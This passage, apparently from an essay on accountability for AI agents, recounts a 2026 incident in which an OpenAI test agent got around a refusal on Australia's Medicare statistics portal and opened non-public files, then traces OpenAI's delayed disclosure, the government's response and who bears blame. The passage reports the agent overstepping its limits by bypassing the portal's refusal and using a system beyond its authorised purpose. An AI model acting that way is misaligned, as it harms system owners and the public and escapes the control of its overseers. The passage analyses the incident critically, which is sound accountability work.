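His examples come mostly from his own projects and have no comparison group, so they show that the method is workable but not that it prevents mistakes. The method does at least direct the supervisor to evidence outside the agent's account.

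### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an agent from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI had given the agent a question about public spending on medicines in an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament, adds that the agent lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models.

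OpenAI had delegated research to an AI agent. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had opened the Medicare web portal to people who wanted aggregate statistics, and had authorised no other use. When the portal refused the agent some information, the agent got around the refusal. It viewed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to an OpenAI spokesperson in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had viewed patient records.

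Pochampally's students would probably have let an agent do this task without asking, since they readily trusted OpenClaw to find and compare information. Omar might likewise approve "looking things up" as a category. But a harmless purpose doesn't reliably predict what an agent will do if it can reach other people's systems. Limiting which sites and files it may open would be safer than giving it general permission to do research.

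| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent opened the files |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovered the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia |
| 11 September | The agency's staff noticed the email |
| 15 September | They confirmed the problem and took the portal offline |
| 19 September | The responsible minister's office told the prime minister's office |
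| 24 September | The government made the incident public |

OpenAI's email came 84 days after the intrusion. For the first 54 of those days, the company apparently didn't know about the intrusion. It was relying on review afterwards, and its review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. Reviewing that many runs is slow and expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* says OpenAI later reported spending more than US$500,000 a day on computing to search for similar incidents.

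OpenAI knew for the other 30 days but did not tell the Australian government. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He conceded that its response "was not good enough" and that it should have given notice sooner, even with partial information. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reported that OpenAI sent the notice to a public inbox for reports of security problems.

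The Australian side was also slow. Nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about the intrusion, partly because Services Australia had rated the impact as low. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it.

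Albanese described an agent that "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", which makes it sound like a pushy person. DeBardeleben objects to similar talk of agents that "went rogue" because it misplaces accountability. But Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and in this case the language does not seem to have diverted blame from the company.

OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend". Although nobody at the company chose to enter the portal, people there chose the task, the reduced safeguards and the agent's internet access, so the intrusion does not necessarily leave a responsibility gap. How much blame they deserve for it depends on what they could reasonably have foreseen in June. Responsibility for the delay after 11 August is clearer, because people knew about the incident and decided when to report it.

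Kwon's appearance before the inquiry fits Bovens's account of accountability fairly well. The inquiry's chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable", and OpenAI apologised publicly. The consequences were still uncertain, since the government was considering whether anyone had broken the law and whether to make companies report such incidents. OpenAI said it would welcome a reporting requirement. A deadline for reporting could have shortened the 30 days of silence, but it could not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI knew there was anything to report.
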